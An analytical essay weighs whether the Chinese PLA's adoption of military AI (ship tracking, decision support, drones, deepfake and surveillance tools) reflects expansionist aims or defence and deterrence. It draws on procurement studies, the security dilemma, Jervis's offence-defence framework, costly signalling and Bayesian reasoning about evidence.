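# Whether Chinese military AI is driven by expansionist aims or by defence and deterrence

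## The question and the terms it needs

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are adopting artificial intelligence to watch the sea, identify targets, advise commanders and steer unmanned vehicles. Analysts disagree about why. Some think China is arming to gain territory and control over its neighbours, while others think it is protecting itself against stronger rivals, above all the United States. Much of the technology is consistent with either view.

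Software that finds American ships could serve either defence or expansion without any change to its code. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) reviews more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals (notices inviting companies to bid for a job) that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted programs to track surface ships by matching data from several sensors, to pick out submarines in sonar recordings, and to help torpedoes home in on targets. If such a system worked and American carriers came to attack the Chinese coast, Chinese missile crews would know where to aim, and an American president who understood that might call off the attack. If China started a war to take Taiwan, the same system would help keep the American fleet too far away to interfere.

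Probasco and her co-authors raise both possibilities. They link ship tracking to a potential invasion of Taiwan, and the PLA's maritime surveillance to the threat that Beijing may see in the US Navy. Analysts use the term counter-intervention for Chinese forces whose job is to keep the United States and its allies out of a war near China. Those forces already have a long reach. The Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the Pentagon's yearly report to Congress, estimated that Chinese strikes would probably be effective out to 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles from the mainland.

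### Who commands the PLA

The PLA is the army of the Chinese Communist Party. The Party's Central Military Commission commands it, Xi Jinping chairs the commission as Party leader, and political officers at lower levels enforce Party policy in the ranks. Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?* reports that after a long purge only two of the commission's seven seats are filled, by Xi and General Zhang Shengmin, who made his name investigating other officers. NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026) reported in October that Zhang had also joined the Politburo, the Party's top governing body, which the purges had left with no soldiers. So "what China wants" in military matters means what a very small group wants, and perhaps mostly what Xi wants.

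The army, the navy, the air force and the rocket force are under the commission, along with newer arms for space, cyberspace, information networks and logistics. Beijing announced a defence budget of about $231 billion for 2024. The Department of War estimates that the true figure was probably between $304 billion and $377 billion, second only to American spending. The PLA has not fought a war in decades, which matters for its interest in AI. Its official tasks include deterring and resisting aggression, opposing Taiwan's independence, protecting China's overseas interests and safeguarding political security at home, and they are too broad to show whether its aims are expansionist or defensive.

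### What military AI does

Most military AI does one of four jobs: it recognises objects, combines sensor data, proposes decisions or steers vehicles.

Image recognition matters because satellites produce too many images for people to search by eye. *1000多万元人民币，台湾就想让AI看清解放军动态？* (2026), an item on the Chinese portal china.com, explains that one sharp image can cover half a province, and that analysts searching it for warships get tired and miss some. Engineers can instead train a model on many labelled pictures until it can mark the ships in new ones. Taiwan's military plans to spend more than ten million yuan on this, according to the item, so the PLA's most likely opponent is buying the same kind of tool to watch the PLA. Chinese researchers have meanwhile tried to automate more of the process. Kong (2026), in *China touts AI 'brain' to speed up satellite targeting*, reported on a system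 that its makers say cuts analysis time and works around obstacles without human intervention.

A single sensor can rarely establish where a ship is. A satellite can observe it only briefly while passing overhead, a crew can switch off the radio beacon that broadcasts the ship's position, and a sonar trace may come from something harmless. Data-fusion software compares the time, place and heading of each detection and joins those that belong to the same ship into one track. A commercial version exists. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence 'exposing' U.S. forces* (2026), the Hangzhou company MizarVision used AI on satellite images and other open data to follow the carriers *Gerald R. Ford* and *Abraham Lincoln* towards the Middle East before this year's Iran war. The company is not part of the PLA, though it holds the certificate that PLA suppliers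 need. American officials and intelligence specialists disagree about how good such tools are, and some suspect that Chinese firms overstate the tools' abilities.

A decision-support system is software that gathers and analyses data and proposes options to a commander. American doctrine divides targeting into six steps: find the target, fix its position and identity, track it, choose a weapon and a moment, strike, and assess the damage. Most of the PLA's targeting requests concern the first three. Other requests go well beyond the battlefield, such as those for software that predicts unrest or political crises from news and social media. Sam Bresnick, who co-wrote the study of PLA requests, told Military Times (*Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence*, 2026) that PLA leaders value such help because most of their people lack battlefield experience.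 The PLA also doubts its own officers' judgement.

The most visible use of Chinese military AI is steering unmanned vehicles. In one request, the PLA sought a way to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances greater than 200 miles. Chinese state television showed a test in which a single soldier supervised some 200 drones. Such displays need some discounting, because the Department of War judged that the unmanned systems China was advertising in 2024 generally still needed people to program fixed targets in advance, fly them remotely or give them extensive instructions.

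The PLA calls the stage of modernisation built on all this "intelligentization". In its account, armies first mechanise by acquiring engines and machines, then "informatize" by linking those machines through networks and data. Intelligentization adds AI to analyse the data, speed up decisions and make strikes more precise. The stages overlap, and Beijing's published goal for 2027 is to advance all three together. The Indian think tank Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* points out that the PLA has demonstrated less than its writers expect, and some of those writers insist that human initiative and creativity will still win wars. Intelligentization is a theory of how armies will fight, so a government could believe it equally well whether it fears an invasion or is planning one.

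### The two readings, and what lies between them

The two readings differ on whether China's leaders would still want more if they felt safe. Feeling safe here means expecting no attack, no blockade and no foreign attempt to bring down Party rule. "More" means territory, or control over other people's choices, beyond what China has now.

On the expansionist reading, China builds military AI to gain territory or control that it would want even if it did not feel threatened, and American forces are chiefly an obstacle. On the defensive reading, China builds military AI to protect what it holds and to deter attack or intervention, and the programmes would lose much of their purpose if it no longer feared either.

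The test is about motive, and conduct is an unreliable guide to motive. A frightened state may strike first because it expects to be worse off later, and a greedy one may stay at peace for decades because it expects war to do it more harm than good. The test also works only if "safe" keeps its ordinary meaning. Otherwise, leaders who could feel secure only by ruling their neighbours would describe every conquest as protection, and the test could not separate expansionist aims from defensive ones.

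Taiwan is the hardest case for these definitions. It governs itself and Beijing claims it, so the label "defensive" depends on whether the status quo means today's distribution of control or Beijing's view that the island is already part of China. Measured by control today, taking Taiwan would be a gain, though it might be the last one. A limited claim is a claim to specified territory that would be satisfied once the state had gained that territory. If its claim to Taiwan is limited, China would want the island however safe it felt, which rules out the purely defensive reading, and would then stop, which rules out open-ended expansion. But until the island changes hands, a limited claimant and an open-ended one would prepare in much the same way. China also has claims in the South China Sea, to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers, and to the Indian state of Arunachal Pradesh. These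 additional claims make "limited" harder to defend, though China could still stop once they were satisfied.

Motives may also be mixed. Xi could want Taiwan for its own sake and also fear the American fleet, while some of the spending serves neither purpose. For example, the PLA has requested portable systems for making deepfakes, fabricated video or audio of real people, for use in Tibet, which has much more to do with Party rule at home than with the United States. Mixed motives are probably the most likely case for any large state, so the important question is which motive would prevail when they conflict, for example if Washington offered real reassurance about China's security in exchange for a concession from Beijing.

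### Deterrence and the security dilemma

Deterrence means preventing an act by making the other side expect to lose more from it than it would gain. Suppose states A and B lie on opposite shores of a sea, and A's leaders are considering seizing one of B's ports. They value the port at 100, put their chance of success at 60 per cent and expect to lose 40 in the war whether or not they take the port. Their expected gain is 0.6 × 100 = 60, which is more than the expected loss, so they attack. Now suppose B has bought sensors and missiles that can find and sink A's ships. A's chance of success falls to 30 per cent and its expected losses rise to 50. The expected gain is now only 30, so A does not attack.

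In another version of the story, A never wanted the port. A's leaders see that B can now sink their ships, but they cannot know why B wanted that ability. To be safe, they buy weapons that can destroy B's sensors. B's leaders find their coast exposed again, take A's purchase as proof of bad intentions, and buy more. This is the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make another less safe, so both arm without wanting conflict. It is one way into an arms race, in which each side builds weapons at least partly in response to the other.

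Something similar appears in how Washington and Beijing describe each other. The Department of War says that the United States does not seek to "strangle, dominate, or humiliate" China and is strengthening its forces in the region only to deter aggression. In the same document, it reports that Beijing believes both American parties want to contain China's rise, and that Beijing objected to American missile deployments in the Philippines and arms sales to Taiwan. The Pentagon is a party to the dispute, so its account of its own motives deserves as much suspicion as Beijing's. A security dilemma exists only if neither side is out for gain. If China would want Taiwan even if it were safe, American worry about Chinese forces is not a misunderstanding, and reassurance alone will not remove it. Anyone who calls the rivalry a security dilemma has therefore already accepted much of the defensive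 reading.

Deterrence, by contrast, is a method, and it can serve any aim. The example can be extended with a third state, C, which is A's friend and which B intends to conquer. B buys the same sensors and missiles to keep A away. A makes the same calculation as before and stays out, so B has deterred A in order to take C's land. When Chinese officials or foreign analysts say that a Chinese weapon is "for deterrence", it is useful to ask whether it deters an attack on China or help for Taiwan.

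### What the state wants, what a programme is for, what it could do later

People arguing about Chinese military AI often confuse what the state wants, what a particular programme is for, and what someone could use it for later. The ship-finding software shows why these questions need separate answers.

The state's motives are the aims of Xi and the few people around him. The programme's purpose is a narrower question and often easier to answer. The PLA knows that American submarines are harder to detect than most Chinese ones, and it wants software that can detect their sound. That answer is fairly secure, but it is compatible with every motive described above, because a navy needs to find submarines whether it expects an attack or must get an invasion force across the Taiwan Strait.

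How a technology is used later depends on what it can do and who controls it by then. Some of the PLA's requests are for maps of ocean temperature, salinity and background noise, which help fishermen, weather forecasters and sonar operators. The same maps would also serve a future leader whose aims differ from Xi's. MizarVision tracked carriers on their way to the Middle East, thousands of miles from Taiwan, so tools that track ships near China can also be used far from it.

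It is a mistake to treat the answer to one question as the answer to another. Software that could support an invasion does not show that Xi has decided on one. Even if Beijing sincerely wants safety, the software could still harm Taiwan. Some programmes may not have a settled purpose yet. Probasco and colleagues think many of the requests are for trials or prototypes, with small budgets and often only three to six months to deliver. The officers who order a prototype may still be finding out what it is good for.

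## Which evidence can tell the two readings apart

A fact about China's military AI helps to settle the argument only if one reading makes that fact more likely than the other does. Ship-tracking software fits both readings about equally well, so it barely helps to choose between them. Analysts who skip this comparison can draw nearly any conclusion from what China owns. *Correspondence: Power and Resolve in U.S. China Policy*, a 2001 letter in the journal International Security, gives an example from an earlier round of the debate, in which both sides inferred China's aims directly from its capabilities. Bill Gertz of The Washington Times treated every Chinese arms purchase as a sign that Beijing wanted to overturn the existing order. Bates Gill and Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution noted that China would lose a direct fight with the United States and concluded that it was no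 threat.

### Weighing a single fact

Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, makes the comparison exact. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × (probability of the evidence if the expansionist reading is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the defensive reading is true)

Statisticians call the fraction on the right the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 2 doubles them.

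Suppose an analyst starts at even odds and learns that the PLA is buying software that recognises targets. Almost any large, modern armed force would buy it, so she puts the probability of the purchase at 0.95 if China is expansionist and 0.90 if it is defensive. The ratio is about 1.06, which raises her probability for the expansionist reading from 50 per cent to about 51. Suppose instead that she learns China is building large landing forces, the ships and troops that put an army ashore against resistance. She puts the probability of this at 0.8 if China is expansionist and 0.4 if it is defensive. The ratio is 2, which raises her probability from 50 per cent to about 67.

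The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Only their ratio affects how much the evidence changes her estimate, so 0.08 and 0.04 would have the same effect as 0.8 and 0.4. Her final estimate also depends on where she started. Someone who began at 20 per cent would end at 33 per cent after learning of the landing forces, and someone who began at 80 per cent would end at 89 per cent, so two honest people can accept the same evidence and still disagree.

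The same rule applies to missing evidence. If China could afford large landing forces and did not build them, that absence would have a probability of 0.2 on the expansionist reading and 0.6 on the defensive one, and the analyst's estimate for the expansionist reading would fall from 50 per cent to 25. If the PLA refused to buy target-recognition software, the probabilities would be 0.05 and 0.10, and her estimate would fall from 50 per cent to 33. A purchase would barely change it, because both readings make a purchase very likely.

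A limited claim to Taiwan is a third possibility. Limited and open-ended claimants need the same landing forces, so the probability of seeing those forces is 0.8 for both, compared with 0.4 for a purely defensive China. If the analyst starts with a third of her belief on each possibility, the landing forces leave her at 40 per cent for open-ended expansion, 40 for a limited claim and 20 for pure defence. She has good reason to doubt that China is purely defensive, but if it does want Taiwan, she knows no more than before about whether it would stop there.

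### The same evidence counted twice

The analyst can multiply the ratios for separate facts only if the facts are independent, meaning that if she assumes either reading is true, learning one fact doesn't change how likely she should think the others are. Military purchases rarely meet that condition. Suppose she starts at even odds and learns that China is building landing ships, training marines to use them and enlarging the docks where they berth. If she gives each fact a ratio of 2 and multiplies, she reaches 8 to 1, or 89 per cent. But one decision to build a landing force would produce all three. Once she knows about the ships, she should expect the marines and the docks under either reading, so they add almost nothing and she should stay near 67 per cent.

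Treating related purchases as independent evidence is an easier mistake to make with software, because there is so much of it. A hundred software purchases, each favouring one reading by a likelihood ratio of only 1.06, would move an analyst from even odds to more than 99 per cent confidence in that reading if she treated them as independent. But many of the PLA's AI-related requests presumably follow from the same doctrine and the same few budgets. Gertz makes this mistake by counting each acquisition as new evidence, and so does anyone who counts each peaceful speech that way.

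### Jervis's four worlds

One argument for the analyst's guess of 0.4 for landing forces under the defensive reading is that a state content with its territory might still want them. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains that offensive arms make sense for such a state if attacking takes far fewer resources than defending, if it would have to retake ground lost early in a war, or if it could not end a war without carrying it onto enemy soil. China, for example, might want some landing ships to recover an islet in the South China Sea. Aggressors also need defensive arms, to guard one frontier while they attack across another.

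Jervis, an American political scientist, asked when states can protect themselves without frightening each other. He thought it depended mostly on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether an outsider can tell a force built for attack from one built for defence. Combining these two factors gives four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
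| **Outsiders cannot tell the forces apart** | World 1. Peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors and gain by striking first. Europe before 1914 came close. | World 2. The security dilemma operates, but weakly, because arms add more to the owner's safety than they take from others. Most of history looks like this. |
| **Outsiders can tell the forces apart** | World 3. Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but aggression is possible, and neighbours must watch closely. | World 4. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive arms, and an aggressor gives itself away by buying them. |

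Purchases are good evidence of motive only in the bottom row, where offensive and defensive forces can be told apart. Jervis argued that contented states in that row can recognise one another and get warning of an attack, because an attacker must first build the forces for it. The warning depends on the build-up being impossible to disguise and taking a fair amount of time. Jervis wrote in 1978 that a build-up almost always does take that long.

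Military AI does not meet the condition. Satellites can photograph a shipyard, but a recognition model sits on a server, and its owner can copy it to a thousand machines without anyone outside noticing. Engineers can also retrain the model on other ships or another coastline far faster than a yard can build a hull. Jervis counts a weapon as purely defensive if it can keep an enemy out but cannot enter the enemy's land, like a fort or a fixed gun. A program that tracks ships has no range or location of its own, so its use depends on what it guides, which may be a battery of coastal missiles or an invasion fleet.

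Weapons that can only be used against an approaching enemy may still support an attack. Jervis observed that anti-aircraft missiles look defensive, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences to cover its troops. Chinese counter-intervention forces might cover an attack across the Taiwan Strait in the same way.

Listening devices can be offensive as well. Submarines that carry nuclear missiles are mostly useful for retaliation, so a country that can find and sink them takes away its rival's deterrent against a nuclear attack. Jervis suggested that a state that wanted to look harmless could therefore give up research on hunting submarines. But he recognised that navies also hunt attack submarines, which sink ships, and need the research to learn whether their own submarines are safe. The sonar software the PLA has requested is ambiguous for the same reason. It would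 threaten American missile submarines if it could find them, but the submarines it is most likely to encounter near China are probably attack submarines.

So AI software belongs in the top row, but its column is harder to determine. Cheap sensors and drones help the side that can wait for enemy ships to approach, which favours Taiwan against a Chinese landing and China against an American fleet. That points to World 2, where defence has the advantage. But a sudden attack can blind forces that depend on satellites and data links, and if both sides come to believe that whoever strikes first will win the fight over networks, they will be in something closer to World 1, where offence has the advantage. Jervis's own experience is a reason for patience. After the 1973 war, many people thought cheap anti-tank missiles had restored the advantage of the defence, but after closer study he could not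 reach a firm judgement.

Outsiders can learn little about motive from the software itself, and more from the forces and equipment that use it. Landing ships, supply vessels and troops trained to occupy a city are slow to build up and hard to hide, and they are more useful for crossing to someone else's coast than for holding one's own. The level of arms spending can also help. Jervis thought it gave important evidence in World 2, his term for conditions where defence has the advantage but offensive and defensive forces look alike. He warned, though, that very high spending may mean only that a state is frightened, and that a government that treats this fear as aggression will make the fear worse.

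### Signals that only one kind of state would send

A state can try to supply evidence of its own motives. Any government can call itself peaceful, so the claim is weak evidence. Theorists of international relations therefore look for costly signals, which are acts that a state with the other motive would lose too much by copying.

In a hypothetical case, a state owns a landing fleet, and its rivals will withdraw forces if it scraps the fleet. The withdrawal is worth 30 units to the state. A state that wants only safety has little use for the ships and loses 10 by scrapping them, so it scraps them for a net gain of 20. A state bent on conquest would lose 60, a net loss of 30, so it keeps them. An observer who sees the ships scrapped can be nearly sure that the state wants only safety, because scrapping them is very likely under that motive and has a probability close to zero under the other.

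In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) shows that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to run risks for the sake of cooperation. The American theorist Charles Glaser applies similar reasoning to arming. He argues that a build-up can persuade a rival that the state wants to expand "for reasons other than security" (quoted in Keren Yarhi-Milo, *In the Eye of the Beholder*, 2013).

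Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, explains why the condition is harder to meet than the example suggests. One difficulty is that a rising state expects to be stronger later. A rising state planning conquest could scrap the fleet now, benefit from the calm, and rebuild in fifteen years when nobody can stop it. If that cuts its loss from 60 to 20, it comes out ahead by scrapping the ships, so doing so no longer distinguishes it from a peaceful state. Yoder thinks this is why American observers had such trouble judging China's aims in the early 2000s. China was cooperating, but it would have had strong reasons to cooperate even if its aims were hostile.

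Honest states may also refuse to send the signal. Suppose the peaceful state needs its ships to protect some islands from a third country, so that scrapping them would leave it 35 worse off. It will keep them, and rivals who take this as proof of ambition will be wrong. Yoder finds that nearly all the reassuring acts scholars usually propose have this defect, because cutting forces, forgoing easy expansion or buying less efficient defensive weapons leaves even an honest sender less secure.

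His remaining difficulty is that one act can have several motives. China might be seeking control of the South China Sea for natural resources, regional military power, command of trade routes or national identity. If the motive is identity or resources, the push is weak evidence on whether China threatens anything the United States considers vital. But a China that wanted to control the trade routes would have good reason to claim that identity was its only motive.

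Yoder argues that threats are easier to believe than assurances, partly because a leader suffers politically for backing down from a public threat, while few voters punish a leader for breaking a promise of restraint to a rival. Yoder's account also gives a reason to interpret fierce language cautiously, since a state that is bargaining gains by seeming to care more than it does. Yoder reads China's shift from playing down Taiwan and the South China Sea to advertising its readiness to fight over them as an attempt to win concessions in this way.

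Beijing has few good ways to signal defensive aims through AI itself. A pledge to keep target-recognition software out of certain weapons is easy to make and hard for outsiders to check, and engineers could reverse it with an update. An expansionist state would therefore make it as readily as a defensive one. Signals that an expansionist state would be reluctant to send would have to involve the things around the software, such as ships, launchers, or inspectors on a base.

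### Rosato's objection

Some scholars think no evidence can tell the two readings apart. In International Security's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015), Notre Dame political scientist Sebastian Rosato defines intentions as a state's plans for threatening or using force over the medium to long term. He argues that only a handful of people know those plans and that they have reasons to keep them secret. He adds that aggressors pretend to be peaceful, while a peaceful state may try to look dangerous to deter attack.

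Rosato argues that indirect evidence of a state's intentions is unreliable too. Great powers seldom disarm enough to prove anything. Their arsenals are also hard to interpret, because they buy a mix of weapons for several missions, and governments at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 could not agree on which weapons were offensive. Joining an international institution shows little, since no one can make a great power obey its rules. Even perfect knowledge of today's plans would not reveal tomorrow's, because leaders are replaced or change their minds. Rosato concludes that if China completes its rise, intense competition with the United States is practically unavoidable. In a later book, he examined supposed friendships between great powers, including Bismarck's Germany and Russia, and reported mistrust in all of them.

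Rosato's argument is about intentions, while the two readings of Chinese military AI are about motives. He stresses that intentions and motives differ, since a state that wants only security may still plan to get it by eliminating a rival.

Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) replied to Rosato in *Correspondence*, in the same journal. Much of the dispute is about how much certainty anyone needs. Rosato shows persuasively that great powers cannot be confident about one another's intentions. But an analyst whose estimate moves from 50 to 67 per cent has still learned something that should affect how many missiles she wants to buy, even though she is not confident either. For evidence to be useless, its likelihood ratio would have to be 1, and Rosato's examples of disguise and mixed arsenals show only that it is often close to 1.

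Yoder shares much of the pessimism about reassurance under shifting power, but argues that partly credible signals remain possible. The declining power can make the rising power's friendly acts more informative by applying some limited containment whatever the rising power does, because a hostile rising power then has less to gain by pretending to be friendly.

Laboratory experiments support the idea that signals can work. In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts, but how often players cooperated matched the predictions less closely. These results are only a modest answer to Rosato, because laboratory participants do not command armies or fear for their regimes.

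The part of his argument that survives best concerns the future, since evidence about Xi cannot settle what a successor will want.

### What governments have looked at

Theories of signalling describe what a careful observer should notice, while Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* examines what governments noticed in practice. It covers British judgements of Nazi Germany before the Second World War, and American judgements of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term. It draws on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, as well as interviews with former officials.

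She compared three accounts of how observers judge a rival's intentions. In the first, they go by the size and growth of the rival's forces, and in the second, by costly acts such as leaving a foreign war or signing a binding treaty. Her own account, which she calls selective attention, is that different observers rely on different evidence. Leaders trust vivid impressions, above all from meeting the other side's leaders, and interpret new facts to fit what they already believe. Intelligence agencies rely on what they are practised at collecting, which is mostly counts of weapons. She found strong support in the archives for selective attention and mixed support for the other two accounts.

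During the Carter years, the Soviet Union's major actions gave conflicting evidence of its intentions. It signed a treaty limiting strategic weapons in June 1979 and invaded Afghanistan that December. Yarhi-Milo finds that Carter and his two main foreign policy advisers, Zbigniew Brzezinski and Cyrus Vance, judged Soviet intentions largely by their own expectations and impressions, while the intelligence agencies reasoned from Soviet military strength. She also reports that decision-makers' inferences in the periods she studied depended little on whether weapons were offensive or defensive, the distinction on which half of Jervis's scheme rests. In Debenedetti's (2016) *Q&A*, she argues that leaders rely so heavily on personal meetings that they often ignore their own experts.

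Her findings describe observers' habits, and she did not ask whether the observers were right. All of them worked for Western democracies judging dictatorships. Still, the habits seem badly suited to military AI. Intelligence agencies that have spent decades counting hulls and missiles have no comparable way to count software, and a president learns nothing about a sonar program from meeting Xi. Ordinary citizens are biased too. In *Quick on the Draw*, Kim (2022) ran a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans and found that they took other states' aggressive acts as evidence of deep hostility but doubted the friendly ones. Such a public will grow more suspicious of China over time even if the evidence is evenly balanced.

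The opposite error is to attribute every hostile act to fear. Scobell and He, in *Half right, all wrong*, argue that Washington focuses too much on what China can do and too little on what its leaders believe. They read Beijing as inward-looking and reactive, and note that it prefers to win Taiwan through economic incentives and grey-zone pressure (coercion short of open war). They are right that capabilities do not reveal intent. But any sensible claimant, including an expansionist one, would prefer to avoid open war, so this preference is weak evidence for the defensive reading.

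### Predictions to fix in advance

The best protection against all this is to write down what each reading predicts before looking at the Chinese record, so that neither can be reinterpreted to fit whatever turns up. The last column gives a rough likelihood ratio. It assumes that China's leaders act on one main motive; mixed motives would pull every ratio closer to 1.

| What to observe | If the expansionist reading is right | If the defensive reading is right | How well it separates them |
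|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | Recognition and tracking software, plus landing ships, long-distance supply and troops for occupying territory, beyond what guarding the coast requires | The same software, attached mainly to coastal missiles, air defence, mines and warning systems | Software hardly at all; landing and occupation forces moderately |
| Statements | Defensive language in public; internal texts that treat new territory or control as worth having for its own sake | Defensive language in public; internal texts that dwell on blockade, encirclement or threats to Party rule | Public statements weakly; internal ones better, if they are genuine |
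| Timing | Programmes grow as money and technology allow, and keep growing when American pressure eases | Programmes follow American deployments and slow down when pressure eases | Moderately, but a worldwide rush into AI would speed up buying under both |
| Conduct towards Taiwan | Pressure grows even while Taipei and Washington leave existing arrangements alone | Pressure rises after steps towards formal independence or closer American military ties, and falls after reassurance | Moderately; a limited claim would also produce the first pattern |
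| Behaviour in talks | Beijing asks for limits on American forces and refuses any on its means of invasion, even for a generous return | Beijing accepts limits that both sides can check, including on its landing forces, if American forces pull back | Strongly, if Washington makes a real offer; a weaker state may also refuse inspection to hide its weakness |

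## Examining what the PLA buys and builds

Ordinary software purchases are weak evidence of whether the PLA is pursuing expansion or defence and deterrence, but a large collection of them could include a few that one explanation fits better than the other. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by three researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, draws on a collection large enough to look for such purchases.

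### How the researchers chose and read the requests

Probasco and colleagues gathered open tenders, requests for price quotations and early announcements of planned purchases. They identified the AI-related ones using a list of keywords and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, a language model that classified each document against a fixed definition. The definition was broad, covering AI software, hardware that might run it, and the collection, processing or labelling of data, but it excluded medical systems. The same model translated the notices into English. The researchers then read a large share of them and went back to the Chinese text for those they analysed.

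They left most requests for robots, autonomous vehicles, chips and satellites to later papers. The remaining requests are mostly for software for finding things, advising people and protecting or attacking networks.

The figure of 9,000 is therefore loose. A contract for storing data could qualify, and the researchers kept doubtful cases in some cyber and space projects where they could not tell whether the PLA wanted machine learning or ordinary software. They did not count requests by task, because some notices were too vague and others covered several tasks at once, so the emphasis they report on countering American strengths is their considered impression from reading the documents. Outsiders can't easily check it, because the notices have gone offline and the researchers, citing the notices' sensitivity, gave no references to individual ones.

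The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems. The collection contains only unclassified notices, which the PLA wrote largely to attract companies that had never worked for it, and China would be unlikely to buy a landing ship that way whatever its aims. The absence is therefore about equally likely whether those aims are expansionist or defensive, so it is not evidence for either. For the same reason, the collection cannot test the more useful prediction, which was about landing and occupation forces.

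Many of these projects are probably cheap, quick trials, and their small budgets may mean that the PLA expects some to fail. China's big defence conglomerates have struggled with this kind of technology, so the PLA is turning to commercial firms, although many procurement notices exclude companies less than three years old. Outsiders don't know which projects produced something that worked. The trials are also weak evidence of motive, because a defensive state and an expansionist one could both fund a three-month prototype.

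### Advice for commanders

The PLA wanted software for its senior leaders that would search the web, show major events in China and abroad on a live display, and predict how a given type of event would develop. One notice described several AI models working together on video, images, speech, text and code from news and government sources. Another was for help drafting plans to respond to such events. The PLA wanted units in the field to have a "collaborative tactical cloud", a fast shared network for reconnaissance and supporting fire, and a program that would match intelligence from several sources to a target's location. A few requests were for software to estimate strike damage.

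PLA doctrine offers some support for the expansionist reading. The Pentagon regards "system destruction warfare" as China's main theory of war. Under this theory, the PLA would paralyse an enemy by hitting its communications, sensors and command posts, and AI would help to find the weak points. Paralysing an enemy quickly suits an attacker who hopes to win before anyone can come to help. But it also suits a defender facing a stronger enemy, and the defender may need speed more because the attacker chooses when to strike. Ukraine, which is fighting off an invasion, has a decision-support system called Delta, and the United States and Israel have their own. Almost any capable armed force would want such software, even one that trusted its officers' judgement more than the PLA does.

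### Ships, submarines and satellites

A program needs a record of normal movements at sea to detect unusual ones, so the PLA asked for models of routine shipping traffic, built from signals from the radio beacons that most vessels carry. It also asked for predictions of tides, currents, waves and fog, and for three-dimensional images of small underwater objects. Another request was for a worldwide system for analysing the underwater environment, using satellite measurements of the sea's height and temperature. Probasco and colleagues concede that it is hard or impossible to tell whether such a project is for research, safety at sea or war. They assumed a military or security purpose because the PLA was the buyer.

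Close to China, these requests fit both readings, as the sonar software does. Goals farther from China reveal more about its intentions. The same researchers wrote *China's AI Arsenal* (2026) for Foreign Affairs. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* summarises their findings, including that Beijing is investing in autonomous underwater vehicles and sensor networks with the long-term goal of tracking American submarines worldwide. Guarding a coast doesn't require knowing where submarines are in the Atlantic. The goal is one of the few items that favour the expansionist reading, but only slightly. An analyst who thinks this goal is one and a half times as likely if China is expansionist would raise her probability for that reading from 50 per cent to 60. Her ratio should not be much higher, because some of those submarines carry nuclear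 missiles, and a government that feared a nuclear attack would also want to know where they were.

In space, the PLA asked for algorithms to work out a satellite's orbit, orientation and probable equipment, and to let satellites in low orbits observe those in higher ones. It also wanted AI tools to detect and interfere with satellite communications. *The Decoder* also lists small robots that would latch on to enemy satellites and disable them. Some of the alarm about "targeting" may come from translation. The Chinese word for "target", 目标, can also mean any object that a program is meant to detect, and Probasco and colleagues warn that some of these notices may concern ordinary observation.

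The satellite-disabling robots are harder to explain as defensive, and they would probably be most useful in the opening hours of a war. An attacker would use them to blind forces that might come to its victim's aid, but a defender would also use them to blind an American fleet before it could strike, and might feel obliged to go first. China publicly opposes weapons in space but has shown that it can destroy a satellite in orbit, so its stated policy is weak evidence of its intentions. Software that detects a change in a satellite's orbit is less suspicious, since any country that owns satellites wants to know whether something is approaching them.

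### Deepfakes and the watching of people

The PLA requested an "intelligent deepfake system" that would collect video, audio, pictures and text in at least ten languages into a "fake sample library", which users could search by keyword or description. They could then put a face from the library on to a person in a video, or generate whole scenes with voices. The PLA also wanted to detect other people's fakes, and one notice specified four detection models and three datasets for testing them.

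Another planned tool was a language model that would gather information from across the internet to analyse targets for what the PLA calls cognitive domain operations, which are attempts to shape what people believe and decide. A simulator would show how a message spreads through an online network and how opinion changes as it does. Chinese military writers see such work as a way to achieve political aims without open war.

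These tools fit the expansionist definition better than ship-tracking software does, because they are meant to influence the choices of people, many of whom would be foreigners. Beijing has already published personal details of nearly 20 Taiwanese officers whom it accused of spreading separatist propaganda. On the defensive reading, a state that feels surrounded has reason to weaken the alliances against it, and a Party worried about foreign influence at home would want to detect fakes. The requests still slightly favour the expansionist reading, or a limited claim to Taiwan, because a library in ten languages is more than the Party needs to police opinion at home.

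Some of this equipment is for use on people within China. The PLA wanted the portable deepfake systems mentioned earlier for Tibet, and another notice combined such systems with translating loudspeakers, vehicle-mounted speakers and drones for addressing crowds. An army occupying foreign territory could use all of this too, but the translation function is better suited to Tibet than to Taiwan, where most people speak Mandarin.

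The surveillance requests have even less to do with foreign policy. In one notice, the PLA sought more than 1,000 cameras, over 250 drones and more than 130 pairs of translating glasses to protect military sites. Other notices were for storage for five million faces, or for a tool to search thousands of people's online histories for gambling and for software that gets round internet censorship. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA may be watching its own personnel. Neither expansionist aims nor defence and deterrence would explain spending money to catch gamblers in its own ranks. The requests show that many entries in a list of "military AI" concern discipline and Party control.

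### What the PLA has shown and fielded

Unlike the PLA's requests, which show what it would like to have, its displays show what Beijing wants others to believe it has. Beijing largely devoted its September 2025 military parade to unmanned vehicles for use on land, in the air and under water, including autonomous aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets. Experts quoted in Euronews' *‘AI is the key to global power status’* (2026) think the extent of China's military AI remains unclear despite such displays.

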